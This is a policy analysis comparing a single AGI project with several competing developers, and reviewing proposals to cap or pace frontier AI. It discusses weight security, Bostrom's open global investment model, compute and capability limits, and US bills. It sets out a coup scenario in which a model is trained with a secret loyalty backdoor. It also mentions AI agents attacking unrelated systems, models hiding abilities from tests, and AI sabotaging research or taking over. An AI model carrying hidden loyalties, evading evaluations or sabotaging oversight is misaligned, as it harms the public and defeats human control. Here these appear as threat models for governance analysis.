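Customers who can switch to a competitor are another check on developers. Competition pushes companies to sell better models sooner and more cheaply, which gives everybody else powerful tools. A monopoly could sell less and charge more. This check would weaken if a developer gained more from using its AI internally than from selling it, because losing customers would then matter less to it.

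Several companies are also harder for a government to absorb than one. Hadshar and Davidson expect the US government to work closely with AGI developers however many there are, but there is only one President, and senior officials have limited time. A single project would get all the attention that five companies would have to share, along with more of the government's other resources, and the project and the government would become less independent of each other.

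Variety may also help against deceptive AI. According to *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a single organisation typically puts less effort into red-teaming (attacking a system to find its flaws) than a whole field does. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues that too much centralisation creates single points of failure.

A merged project could reproduce some of these checks by publishing its risk analyses, staying out of the media business and, as in the partial merger described earlier, letting other companies sell its models. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such promises would hold, because they would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival".

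A single project's charter might, for example, require it to sell its best model within three months of training. If its leaders suspended the rule in an emergency, buyers could not turn to a rival, and the officials responsible for enforcing the charter might depend on the project's AI. A company with four close rivals that withheld its best model would start losing the revenue it needs to fund its next one. Hadshar and Davidson had seen no plan for a single project that came close to solving this problem. The kill switches and divided encryption keys that MacAskill later proposed would be harder to revoke than a charter, if the host country let anyone install them.

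### How a single project could make a coup easier

Seizing a country has always required the cooperation of many soldiers, police officers and officials, any of whom might refuse. Bostrom (2025) points out in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that AGI could automate much of intelligence analysis, propaganda, policing and military work, and so could be useful for staging coups. A plotter with enough AI would need far fewer people to cooperate.

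A coup through a single project might go like this:

1. The project's leaders keep the strongest model for themselves. No competitor forces them to sell it.
2. They train a secret loyalty into it, so that it appears to serve everyone but will obey them when it matters. Few people outside the project have the expertise to find this.
3. The government and the armed forces come to rely on the model, because the project is already close to them and nobody else offers anything as good.
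4. The leaders act, and nobody has comparable AI with which to resist.

The plot could just as well begin in the White House, with the project's leaders as accomplices. The project's secrecy would make the plot easier to hide. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew of the Manhattan Project, and that Harry Truman, then vice president, did not learn of it until Roosevelt died.

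More developers do not help at every step. Suppose any given developer has a 20 percent chance of being willing to help a plotter. With one project, the plotter finds an accomplice 20 percent of the time. With five independent developers, the chance that at least one is willing is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67 percent.

Having more developers makes it easier for a plotter to find an accomplice. But with five developers, the accomplice would control only one of five strong AIs, and the other four developers could expose the plot or help defend against it. They may offer little protection if one developer is far ahead of the rest, or is the only one whose models run inside the military.

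Hadshar and Davidson also worry that, even without a coup, fewer people would have a say in what the future looks like, and humanity would probably explore fewer kinds of future.

### Security of model weights

If a thief copies a model's weights, the developer can't get them back. Merging the Western developers would leave fewer security systems to defend, and the merged project would have a larger budget and probably the government's best protection. But it would also be a more valuable target, and other countries might attack it harder and earlier, before its defences were ready. Each additional employee or building is also another way in, so a project much larger than the companies it replaced could be easier to break into.

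Hadshar and Davidson think the weights would be harder to steal and that the motive to steal them would be stronger, and they do not know how these balance out. Some invented numbers show why the answer depends on what one fears. If each of five companies has an independent 10 percent chance of losing its weights in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41 percent.

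Now suppose that a merged project attracts three serious attacks a year, and that its better defences hold each one to a 5 percent chance of success. The chance of a theft is

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14 percent.

In this example, the merger cuts the risk that at least one frontier model is stolen from 41 to 14 percent. But for a foreign government that wants only the leader's model, the chance of success rises from 10 to 14 percent. The 41 percent is probably too high because it treats the companies' risks as independent, when one hacking technique might work on several of them or on none. Still, the example fits Hadshar and Davidson's view that a merger is more likely to slow the general spread of dangerous models than to keep them from China, which would have both the skill to steal them and a stronger motive.

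### What securing several developers would take

Most discussions of this subject use a scale of five security levels from RAND, a research institute. *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, explains that level 1 stops only amateurs, level 3 deals with criminal syndicates and insiders, and level 5 is for a developer that is a state's priority target.

OpenAI and Anthropic are both at or just below level 3, according to two people who spoke to the *Financial Times* in December 2026. Faisal (2026) summarises the newspaper's report in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the assessments and said RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. But Anthropic had conceded in its August risk report that neither its safeguards nor those of any other frontier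 developer covered states using previously unknown software flaws.

This counts against Hadshar and Davidson's position, which assumes that several Western projects could become secure enough. Two years after they wrote, the two best-known projects apparently are not secure enough. The same evidence gives less support to a merger, because combining two companies at security level 3 does not produce one at level 5.

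To secure several developers, a government would first have to be willing to provide the security itself or require it by law. Hadshar and Davidson expect the US government to be willing, since it wants to keep model weights from China. Faisal reports that Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the labs could do much more on security and should be required to.

A security requirement would also have to bind every leading developer at about the same time. Good security takes staff and months of work, and a company that pauses to do it alone falls behind its competitors. Anthropic's decision to delay its next model, partly for security, shows that a company will sometimes accept this. A rule that covered all American developers would remove most of the disadvantage against domestic competitors, though Chinese labs could still use the time to catch up.

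Several sites would also need enough expertise and suitable hardware. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, reaching level 5 without losing productivity would take unprecedented coordination between AI companies, cloud and data-centre providers, and governments. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach that level. Money is probably not the main obstacle. Even if top-level security cost a company $2 billion a year, a purely illustrative figure, that would be about 5 percent of what Anthropic now spends on compute and infrastructure. Developers also share suppliers, so a government that secured the data centres of a few cloud companies would solve part of the problem for several developers at once.

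Guarding the weights would still leave the training methods exposed. RAND has drawn up a separate set of security levels for algorithmic insights, knowledge of how to train better models, and finds them harder to protect than weights because they are more widely distributed. Employees can take this knowledge with them even though no single server holds all of it. A merger of five companies might make this worse, since one well-placed spy could learn what the companies used to keep from each other.

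### What Hadshar and Davidson conclude

Overall, Hadshar and Davidson think it is "very unclear whether centralizing would be good or bad". Their best guess, which they describe as very uncertain, is that centralisation is "probably net bad, because of risks from power concentration". They are more confident that no one should feel very sure that centralising would be good.

They list several ways their guess could be wrong. Adequate security might be possible only for a single project. Regulation might fail to restrain the race between Western companies, especially because the field is so young. China might lack the compute to respond to a merger, or someone might design a single project with checks that work.

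Hadshar and Davidson may also underrate the danger from AI itself. They put the chance of doom from misaligned AI below 10 percent, while many people who favour a merger put it much higher. Suppose that a merger would cut this risk by a tenth but add 3 percentage points to the risk of permanent dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. Someone who starts at 8 percent would see the risk from AI fall by only 0.8 points, so they should oppose the merger. At 50 percent the fall would be 5 points, which is enough to justify it. People can therefore agree about a merger's effects and still disagree about whether to have one. However, Hadshar and Davidson's view also rests on their doubt that a merger would significantly reduce the risk of an AI takeover.

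They think how well either arrangement is governed matters more than which one is chosen. Well-regulated rivals would be much better than badly regulated ones, and an accountable single project would be much better than one that answered to a few powerful people.

### Measures against hoarding

A policy of keeping several developers fails if one of them gets far ahead, so its supporters need a way to keep the others competitive. Hadshar and Davidson suggest outside oversight, cheap access and compulsory sale of weights. They think such measures, implemented well, could make a decisive strategic advantage very unlikely, although the leader would still be hugely powerful.

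Oversight spreads the leading developer's technology the least. Inspectors would check how the developer trains and uses its AI, mainly to stop it from seeking influence by illegitimate means. They would have to learn a good deal about its methods, so there would be more people whom a foreign intelligence service could recruit.

Cheap access lets more people use powerful models while the developer keeps the weights. The developer can watch for misuse and cut off a customer, which makes this measure fairly easy to reverse. Customers can still copy a model's abilities through distillation. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), the Chinese companies that American security agencies accused of doing this had drawn on Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Those models come from four developers, so strict screening by one would have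 achieved little if the others were lax. The measure also depends on oversight, because outsiders can't tell whether the models on sale are close to the leader's best without knowing what the leader hasn't released.

Compulsory sale is the riskiest option. Every buyer gets a full copy of the model, can strip out its safeguards, and could have it stolen. If each company has a 10 percent annual chance of theft, as assumed earlier, selling one model to four competitors raises the annual chance that someone steals it from 10 to 41 percent. The faster AI improves, the more recent a model with a tenth of the leader's effective compute will be, so the models sold under the rule would be newest when progress was fastest.

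A government could require buyers to have excellent security before they buy the leading developer's models. If it required security level 5, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would currently qualify. The government would also have to set a price, and a low price would tempt followers to stop training their own models and wait for the leader's.

Hadshar and Davidson also mention requiring developers to get a central body's approval before they train significantly more capable AI. That would work much like a cap.

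### Bostrom's open global investment model

Bostrom, whose early work did much to establish the one-developer picture, has since proposed an "open global investment" model for governing AGI, which works with either one company or several. Companies would build AGI under government regulation, and people worldwide could buy shares in them. The companies would have stronger internal governance than usual, and the host government would commit not to nationalise them or impose special punitive taxes. Bostrom calls this "basically the status quo", though he adds that the status quo resembles it only imperfectly, and he says he does not hold the idea with great conviction. The resemblance has grown since he wrote, as SpaceX has become a public company and Anthropic has filed to do the same.

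Bostrom prefers this to a new institution because property law already exists and powerful people have reasons to defend it. A foreign government that owned part of an American AGI company would share in its profits and have some say in its decisions, so it might feel less need to race or sabotage the project. He suggests that a single country might be allowed to hold up to 20 percent.

If there is to be one lead company, the government would help it get ahead by subsidising it and restricting its competitors' access to chips. The company could buy those competitors, and the government would agree not to enforce antitrust law. If there are to be several companies, the government would do none of this. Bostrom does not choose between the two versions. He thinks competition is better if AGI is basically one more general-purpose technology, because it brings faster progress and lower prices.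 But if misaligned superintelligence is the main danger, the leading developer needs to be able to pause, which is harder with competitors close behind. Also, if one company declines to build a harmful product, another might build it.

Bostrom bases his case that the model is fair on a comparison of Gini coefficients, which measure inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to almost 1 (one person has everything). If the United States nationalised AGI and gave every American an equal stake, 4.2 percent of the world's people would own all of it, and the coefficient would be about 0.96 (1 − 0.042). Bostrom estimates the coefficient for worldwide share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92. Globally, then, even today's very unequal shareholding is less unequal than American public ownership would be.

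The comparison is more informative about money than about control. Bostrom's illustrative company has three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. If 90 percent of the shares are in the first class, 9 percent in the second and 1 percent in the third, holders of the third class have about 85 percent of the votes. He says voting rights should ideally be spread widely too, but founders rarely volunteer for this.

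*Open global investment comparisons and critique* collects other objections to the model. One is that the model needs governments to respect investors' rights, and even the United States may be unable to credibly promise this once AGI is at stake. Bostrom replies that this affects how likely the model is to come about, not whether it is desirable. That seems to dismiss the problem too quickly, since he recommends the model largely because it is practical. The computer engineer Wei Dai objects that the model would reward lab leaders and early investors for having increased the risk to everyone. Bostrom answers that punishing people afterwards for following existing incentives might be a mistake, and that higher taxes would be compatible with his plan.

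Protecting AGI companies from the government can also conflict with keeping them under its control. Bostrom would place some data centres abroad and perhaps let a group of countries jointly shut down the American ones if the US government seized the company. The same arrangements could make it harder for the government to act against a company that had become dangerous.

### Whether a few firms tied to one government are independent

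Most of the case for several developers depends on their being independent of each other and of the state. Bostrom's account of the American defence industry gives some reason to doubt that they would be. Lockheed Martin, Boeing and Northrop Grumman are private companies, but the government is their main customer, decides who gets security clearances, places its own staff in their factories and can compel them to give its orders priority. If AGI developers end up in the same position, they may all follow the same government instructions, however many of them there are.

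American developers also rent computers from the same few cloud companies, and wider share ownership could give them common owners. Bostrom notes that three asset managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control about a quarter of the votes in S&P 500 companies. An investor with stakes in every developer has little reason to want one to expose another.

For now, the US government has less power over OpenAI and Anthropic than over defence contractors, because the two companies sell mainly to businesses and the public. They could afford to lose a government contract and could challenge the government in court. Stricter security would make them somewhat less independent, because a government that vets a company's staff and guards its data centres is well placed to control it. The measures that protect several developers from China could therefore make them less useful as a check on the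 US government.

How much protection several developers offer depends on who might seize power. Having several is a real safeguard against one company's leaders, even if every developer works closely with the government, because the other developers and the government would both have reason to resist. It offers much less protection against a president who already commands the army and can give orders to every developer. In that case, the main protection would have to come from courts, Congress and employees who refuse to go along.

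## The view that all developers should be held to the same cap

The same cap can apply to any number of developers, so its supporters don't have to decide how many there should be. Their case starts from the companies' own claim that each would like to go more slowly but would lose too much by doing so alone. If one company slows down while its competitors carry on, it loses customers, staff and influence over what happens next. A limit that binds every company removes most of that disadvantage.

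### From an employees' letter to a limit on superintelligence

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a short public statement. They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, that the world might need to buy time, and that competition discouraged each company and country from slowing down on its own. The signatories included Amodei and Kaplan of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind.

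The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research. This is much less than a cap, and someone could favour it without wanting to slow down yet. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, signed because the statement would help create common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. A company that would slow down if others did needs to know that the others are willing to do the same.

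Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for an actual slowdown that September. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier company, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits with government support, and that democracies then seek agreement with authoritarian governments.

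On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned this into principles for legislation. Developers would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. The government or licensed testers could block training as well as release. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. Developers would have to wait before using a new model to help build a better one, and could not cross certain capability thresholds until their safety and security had improved to match. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, says the rules would cover only companies at or near the frontier.

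Altman and Brockman proposed a different limit on the same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. The limit could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Unlike most arguments for a cap, theirs covers AI that does what its makers intend. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI leaders beg*, quote their warning that even perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding.

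Altman and Brockman also credit competition with giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power, so they want several developers under a common limit. But their proposal leaves out most of what it would need to work. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

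### Pacing without a pause

Amodei accepts pacing but rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He thinks a pause might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would deprive the world of great benefits, and that developers can build AI safely if they take enough time. He also thinks the 2023 calls for a pause came too early. Models at the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling more dangerous ones. Today's models do show such behaviour, and he believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

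Even some people who want AI to advance quickly support pacing. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) sums up this position as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". This makes sense if a disaster would lead governments to shut the industry down for longer than pacing would have delayed it.

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks pacing is far too weak. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he criticises Anthropic's voluntary promise not to use a new frontier model to improve future models for the first 14 days after training. If six more generations of models would bring AI to the point where nobody could stop it, the promise would delay that point by 6 × 14 = 84 days. Häggström compares Anthropic to a driver who knows there is a cliff somewhere in the fog and slows down slightly when he should stop.

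Amodei wants the law to impose a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. On Häggström's assumptions, that would give 360 to 540 days of delay, near the lower end of the year or two that Amodei hopes for. Häggström also assumes that no progress happens during the waits, which favours Amodei's proposal.

Häggström and Amodei also disagree about whether a company should wait for its competitors before stopping. Häggström believes that a company that thinks it may be on course to destroy the world should stop unconditionally. Amodei will adopt the 14 days alone but not the longer period. If competitors carried on at full speed, stopping alone might gain little time, but it would be strong evidence that the company meant its warnings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Anthropic's strategy of leading by example pushes others to race towards superintelligence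 as well as to match its safety practices, which he calls "woefully inadequate".

### Limits on training compute

A limit on the compute used to train a model is the easiest kind to write down, because it needs no judgement about what the model can do. An H100 chip performs at most about 10^15 operations per second. At 40 percent of that speed, a run of 10^26 operations would take about 16,000 of these chips six months. An inspector who knows how many chips a company has can therefore estimate the largest model it could have trained.

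The number of training operations has become a poor guide to which models are at the frontier. California's AI safety law of 2025 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. By Kaplan's figures, a cap with the same threshold would miss most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some at the frontier. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), an Anthropic employee clarified that Kaplan's figure includes reinforcement learning, so the figure is not low because it leaves out that later stage of training.

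In a reply to that post, the forum user Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's strongest models having used more. He guesses that Fable 5.0 may have needed about 3 × 10^26 operations and that methods developed since have made training about three times as efficient. If so, a 10^26 limit would have stopped Anthropic from training Fable 5.0 at the time but would allow it to train an equally good model now.

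As training becomes more efficient, a fixed limit on compute permits better models every year. If training became three times as efficient annually, a regulator who wanted to hold capability steady would have to lower the limit from 10^26 to 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two. With each reduction, more organisations could afford to train a model at the limit, including some that could never have afforded a frontier model before.

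### Limits on the share of compute spent on research

A government could instead limit how much of a company's compute goes toward making AI more capable. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has published two versions of this idea.

In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest that developers use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for improving capabilities. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from their safety share. Any advance they made there would also help their competitors, so auditors would not have to decide whether an experiment was really about safety. Before these rules were ready, the government could impose a temporary pause by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers.

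Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a looser limit of 15 percent on capabilities research. They estimate that a limit starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They say they are not very confident in any detail of the plan, and they think a year would probably be too short to prevent an AI takeover unless governments used it to set up something more durable.

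A simple calculation suggests that a year is about right. If a company's research share falls from a to b while its total compute grows g-fold a year, its research compute runs

12 × log(a/b) / log(g) months

behind where it would otherwise have been. This is the formula for the gain from pooling compute, run in reverse. OpenAI spent roughly half of its 2025 compute on research, by Epoch AI's figures, and its compute spending grows about threefold a year. Cutting the share from 50 to 15 percent would therefore set its research compute back about 13 months, and cutting it to 5 percent would set it back about 25.

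Progress would slow by less than research compute if researchers could make up for some of the missing experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

progress in methods ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

Reducing research compute to 30 percent of its former level while leaving labour unchanged would cut the rate of progress to about 58 percent of what it was. But Larsen and Dean also count the AI systems that help with research towards the 15 percent. If AI did nearly all the labour, labour and compute would fall together, and the rate would drop to 30 percent. A cap on research compute would slow progress more as companies automated more of their research.

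Tadepalli thinks research compute has already caused much of the recent acceleration. A company has a strong reason to give its researchers more chips when they become more productive. After accounting for this, he calculates that AI is responsible for less than half of Anthropic's speed-up, compared with METR's estimate of about 80 percent. If he is right, regulators could undo more of the speed-up by limiting research compute than METR's figure suggests.

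The hard part is defining research that improves capabilities. A company might describe an experiment as product development, or train its next model on conversations with its customers. Westover and Sheffield (2026) observe in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* that counting everything a company does as capabilities work would be simple and hard to evade. But it would leave no compute for safety research and discourage companies from giving outsiders access to their models, even though such access spreads power and knowledge of what the models can do. Westover and Sheffield therefore exclude some activities but count doubtful cases as capabilities work, and ignore anything that uses little compute.

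Larsen and Dean want each company to log its workloads, sort them into categories and publish the totals, with an independent auditor checking the result. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already includes a snapshot of the company's compute allocation, along with measures of how much of its research is done by AI and how well people oversee AI agents.

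### Limits on what models can do

A limit on capability comes closest to what most supporters of a cap care about, but it requires measuring capability. Lifland and colleagues suggest a combined score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, with some tests kept secret so that companies cannot prepare for them. The tests would have to cover unreleased models. Even then, the measurements may become less reliable just as they start to matter. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR reported in November that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

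OpenAI favours perplexity, another way of expressing pretraining loss. A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among four equally likely options, so a lower perplexity is better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that each company adopt common limits based partly on this measure and promise not to cross one until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring its AI.

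Perplexity is convenient because it is a single number and can be measured before a company turns the model into a product. But it is an odd measure of how far AI exceeds people, because language models have long been better than people at predicting text. A limit "relative to people" therefore cannot mean human performance on that task, and somebody would have to decide which perplexity corresponds to which level of ability in science, hacking or persuasion.

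Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit. Loss does not measure gains from reinforcement learning, so a company that had reached the perplexity limit could keep improving its models with the method that produced OpenAI's o1. The limit would work better combined with tests of the finished model, and Pachocki's proposal allows for other measurements.

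### Waiting periods

Amodei's waiting period regulates how a developer uses a model it has already trained, to interrupt the cycle in which each model speeds up work on the next. AI's contribution to that work may already be strong. Noahpinion's *should we pace ai self improvement* reports that Anthropic's models improved performance on an open problem in AI safety by 97 percent in five to seven days, while two human researchers achieved 23 percent in a similar time.

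Suppose a company needs 120 days to produce each new generation, and research stops entirely while it waits to use the new model. A 14-day wait would cut the pace to 120/134, or about 90 percent, of its original level. A 90-day wait would cut it to 57 percent. In practice the company could continue research with its older models and human researchers, so the slowdown would be smaller. Its size would depend largely on how much better the new model is than the old one.

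Lifland and colleagues suggest a much longer delay, under which companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. Usefully, this rule becomes stricter as AI speeds up. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a nine-month-old model has about a sixth as much as the newest one, and if it grows a hundredfold, about a thirtieth. The rule would also delay the moment when an AI system capable of sabotaging research helped train its successor.

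### Limits on risk

All these limits are substitutes for a direct limit on risk, which Lifland and colleagues consider ideal in principle. Independent assessors would estimate how likely each company was to cause an existential catastrophe, and the government could, for example, require companies to keep that risk below 1 percent a month. A company with safer methods could then develop AI faster than a careless one. Several companies might agree to use AI methods that were ten times less efficient but safer, because this would lower each company's measured risk.

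The number of developers matters more for this kind of cap than for any other. At 1 percent a month, one company would run a risk of about 11 percent in a year (1 − 0.99^12). Five companies with independent risks would together run a risk of about 45 percent (1 − 0.99^60). The regulator would have to set a total for the whole field and divide it among the companies, so each new entrant would reduce the others' shares.

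Nobody can yet estimate such risks with nearly enough precision. Lifland and colleagues admit that subjective assessments would make the system vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government. They would start with the cruder limits and move to the system gradually.

### Plan A and Plan S

Larsen and Dean name two longer-term designs that could follow a one-year delay. One is the AI Futures Project's own Plan A, published in *AI 2040*, an international effort to control the pace of frontier AI development. The other is Plan S, an international agreement proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded.

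Plan A would allow progress to continue and require developers to publish their advances in training methods. As backslashN describes the reasoning, governments would monitor every computing cluster large enough to make dangerous use of those methods, so publication would help the monitored developers and be of little use to anyone else.

Kaplan's figure weakens that reasoning. If a frontier model needs 10^26 operations, a secret project could train one in six months with 16,000 H100s, under 2 percent of the chips that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. If published methods made training three times as efficient, the project would need about 5,000. Another commenter on backslashN's post concludes that covert projects are easier than Plan A's designers assumed and that a pause under the plan could not last as long. Nesov is less worried because the risk depends on how much compute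 the truly dangerous capabilities require, and the strongest models may need several times more than Kaplan's figure.

MIRI's approach is much stricter. A draft treaty that its researchers published in November 2025 would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and restrict research into better training methods. The research restrictions address the weakness in Plan A by slowing the fall in the compute needed for a dangerous model. But governments would have to police what scientists study as well as what they do with large computers. About 160 H100s can complete a run of 10^24 operations in six months, so hundreds of organisations could reach the limit. This might be tolerable, since models at that level would be far less capable than today's best.

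Plan A would help followers catch up by giving them the leader's methods, whereas MIRI's treaty would stop all developers well short of the current frontier, at a capability level where having many developers is less dangerous.

### Three proposals in Congress

Members of the US Congress had put forward three major AI proposals by early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None is law, but all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

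Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so it has no cap in the usual sense, although the power to block a model could work like one. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. A requirement that applies only at release would do little about models that a company kept for its own research, where recursive self-improvement would happen.

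The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to what Amodei wants. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. By then, effective compute at the frontier would have grown about 32-fold at a rate of tenfold a year, or a thousandfold at a rate of a hundredfold a year.

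Amodei agrees with some of what the bills have in common. He wants federal law to set minimum requirements that states can exceed, and he opposes any weakening of existing liability. Mowshowitz supports him on both points. Liability alone would probably be too weak, because a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

### How followers catch up with a leader at the limit

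A limit on capability makes the field more crowded at the top. The leader has to stop or slow down at the limit, while its followers can continue at their old pace until they reach it. Measure capability in months of progress at the old pace, and suppose that the leader now moves at a fraction r of that pace. A follower that starts L months behind closes the gap by 1 − r months every month and catches up after

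L / (1 − r) months.

| Follower's lag when the cap begins | Leader stops completely | Leader moves at half its old pace | Leader moves at four fifths of its old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 15 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 12 months | 30 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 24 months | 60 months |

Parekh reports Amodei as saying that the American labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. A complete stop at a fixed capability level could therefore increase the number of leaders from three to eight or ten within about a year, if the followers had enough compute to reach that level.

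Followers would probably slow down too. Lifland and colleagues argue that a cap on American companies would also hold back Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to distil and fewer advances to steal. If the leader slowed to half its old pace and a follower six months behind slowed to three quarters of its own, the follower would need 24 months to catch up, instead of the 12 it would need at full pace. A follower that depended entirely on copying would never pass the leader.

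Other caps change the ranking less. If every company may spend 15 percent of its compute on research, the company with the most chips still does the most research. On Epoch's figures for 2025, OpenAI would have 2.8 times as much research compute as SpaceXAI under such a rule, the same as the ratio of their total compute.

| Kind of cap | Figures proposed | Easiest way round it | Effect on the leader's advantage |
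|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^27 operations (MacAskill) or 10^24 (MIRI) | Better training methods | Shrinks, unless the leader's methods stay ahead |
| Share of compute for research | 5 or 15 percent | Relabelling research | Mostly stays, because larger companies can still do more |
| Capability | No agreed figure | Hiding abilities from the tests | Disappears as followers reach the limit |
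| Waiting period | 14, 60 to 90, or about 270 days | Using older models for research | Shrinks if followers catch up during the wait |
| Risk | Below 1 percent a month, as an example | Optimistic assessments | Goes to whoever can show that its methods are safe |

A waiting period would need careful drafting. Suppose Alder must wait 90 days before using its new model for research, and Birch trains an equally good model on day 80. If the rule covers only models that advance the frontier, Birch might be able to use its model immediately, ten days before Alder, so the rule would reward companies for arriving second. If every model has its own 90-day clock, Alder keeps its 80-day lead.

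A capability cap would also make it cheaper to stay in the field. If it cut the research spending each frontier developer needs from $25 billion a year to $10 billion, a market with $100 billion a year to cover that spending could support ten developers instead of four. However, competition among ten nearly identical products would push prices down. If lower prices cut the $100 billion to $60 billion, the market could support six developers.

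Having many companies at the cap is a problem if models at the cap are already dangerous. If ten companies each had a system that could help someone attack a power grid, one careless company would be enough to cause a disaster. The companies would also be evenly matched when the cap was lifted, so each would have a strong reason to hurry. A company with a clear lead could have given up some of it to be more careful.

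But having many competitors also makes it harder for one to dominate. A company that shares the frontier with nine others is unlikely to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and it cannot charge monopoly prices or easily hide what its models can do. Companies behind the leader also have good reason to support a cap that lets them catch up. The leader has the most to lose, yet Anthropic, which had the highest revenue of any AI developer and a very strong unreleased model, was among the companies asking for a limit.

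On balance, the prospect of other developers catching up strengthens the case for a cap set well below the level at which a single misuse or accident would be catastrophic, but weakens the case for a cap set just short of that level. Pachocki's limits would reduce the problem because each company could go further only when its own monitoring was good enough, so companies that reached the limit together would not automatically be allowed to cross it together.

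### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's November plan as regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself. VandeHei and Allen report his argument that risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators cost about the same whatever a company's size, so big labs can afford them but the many businesses that make small custom models cannot.

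A fixed compliance cost would weigh more heavily on smaller companies, which partly supports Sacks's objection. A cost of $50 million a year would take less than 0.1 percent of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate but nearly half of Zhipu's. However, Amodei's rules would apply only at or near the frontier, so a firm that adapts a small model for its own use would be exempt. The objection is stronger for a start-up that is about to catch up, because it would first face the full cost just as it became a threat to the leaders. A regulator could reduce this burden by charging companies for evaluations in proportion to their revenue.

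Established companies could benefit from a cap on capability even though it would let competitors catch up rather than keep them out. These companies are spending enormous sums to outdo each other, and OpenAI's losses exceed its revenue. A rule that made everyone spend less on research would save them money, much as a cartel would, and such agreements raise antitrust concerns for that reason. This selfish interest does not show that the cap is a bad idea, but it is a reason not to let these companies set its level.

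### Who should decide the pace

Dave Karpf, who often analyses technology executives' manifestos, accepts that Amodei is sincere. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he objects that Amodei's plan would let the industry regulate itself and that its details suit Anthropic. He also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay taking the company public. When Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing AI, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who writes about algorithms and society, told Scientific American that he did not think it was a genuine call to slow down.

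Karpf is particularly sceptical of embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the government requires banks to accept those supervisors and can impose large fines. Karpf asks who would pay the evaluators. If Anthropic or its investors did, the evaluators' independence would be doubtful. If they earned a fifth as much as the staff around them, they would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to the relationship between the accounting firm Arthur Andersen and its client Enron, the energy company whose fraud Andersen failed to stop.

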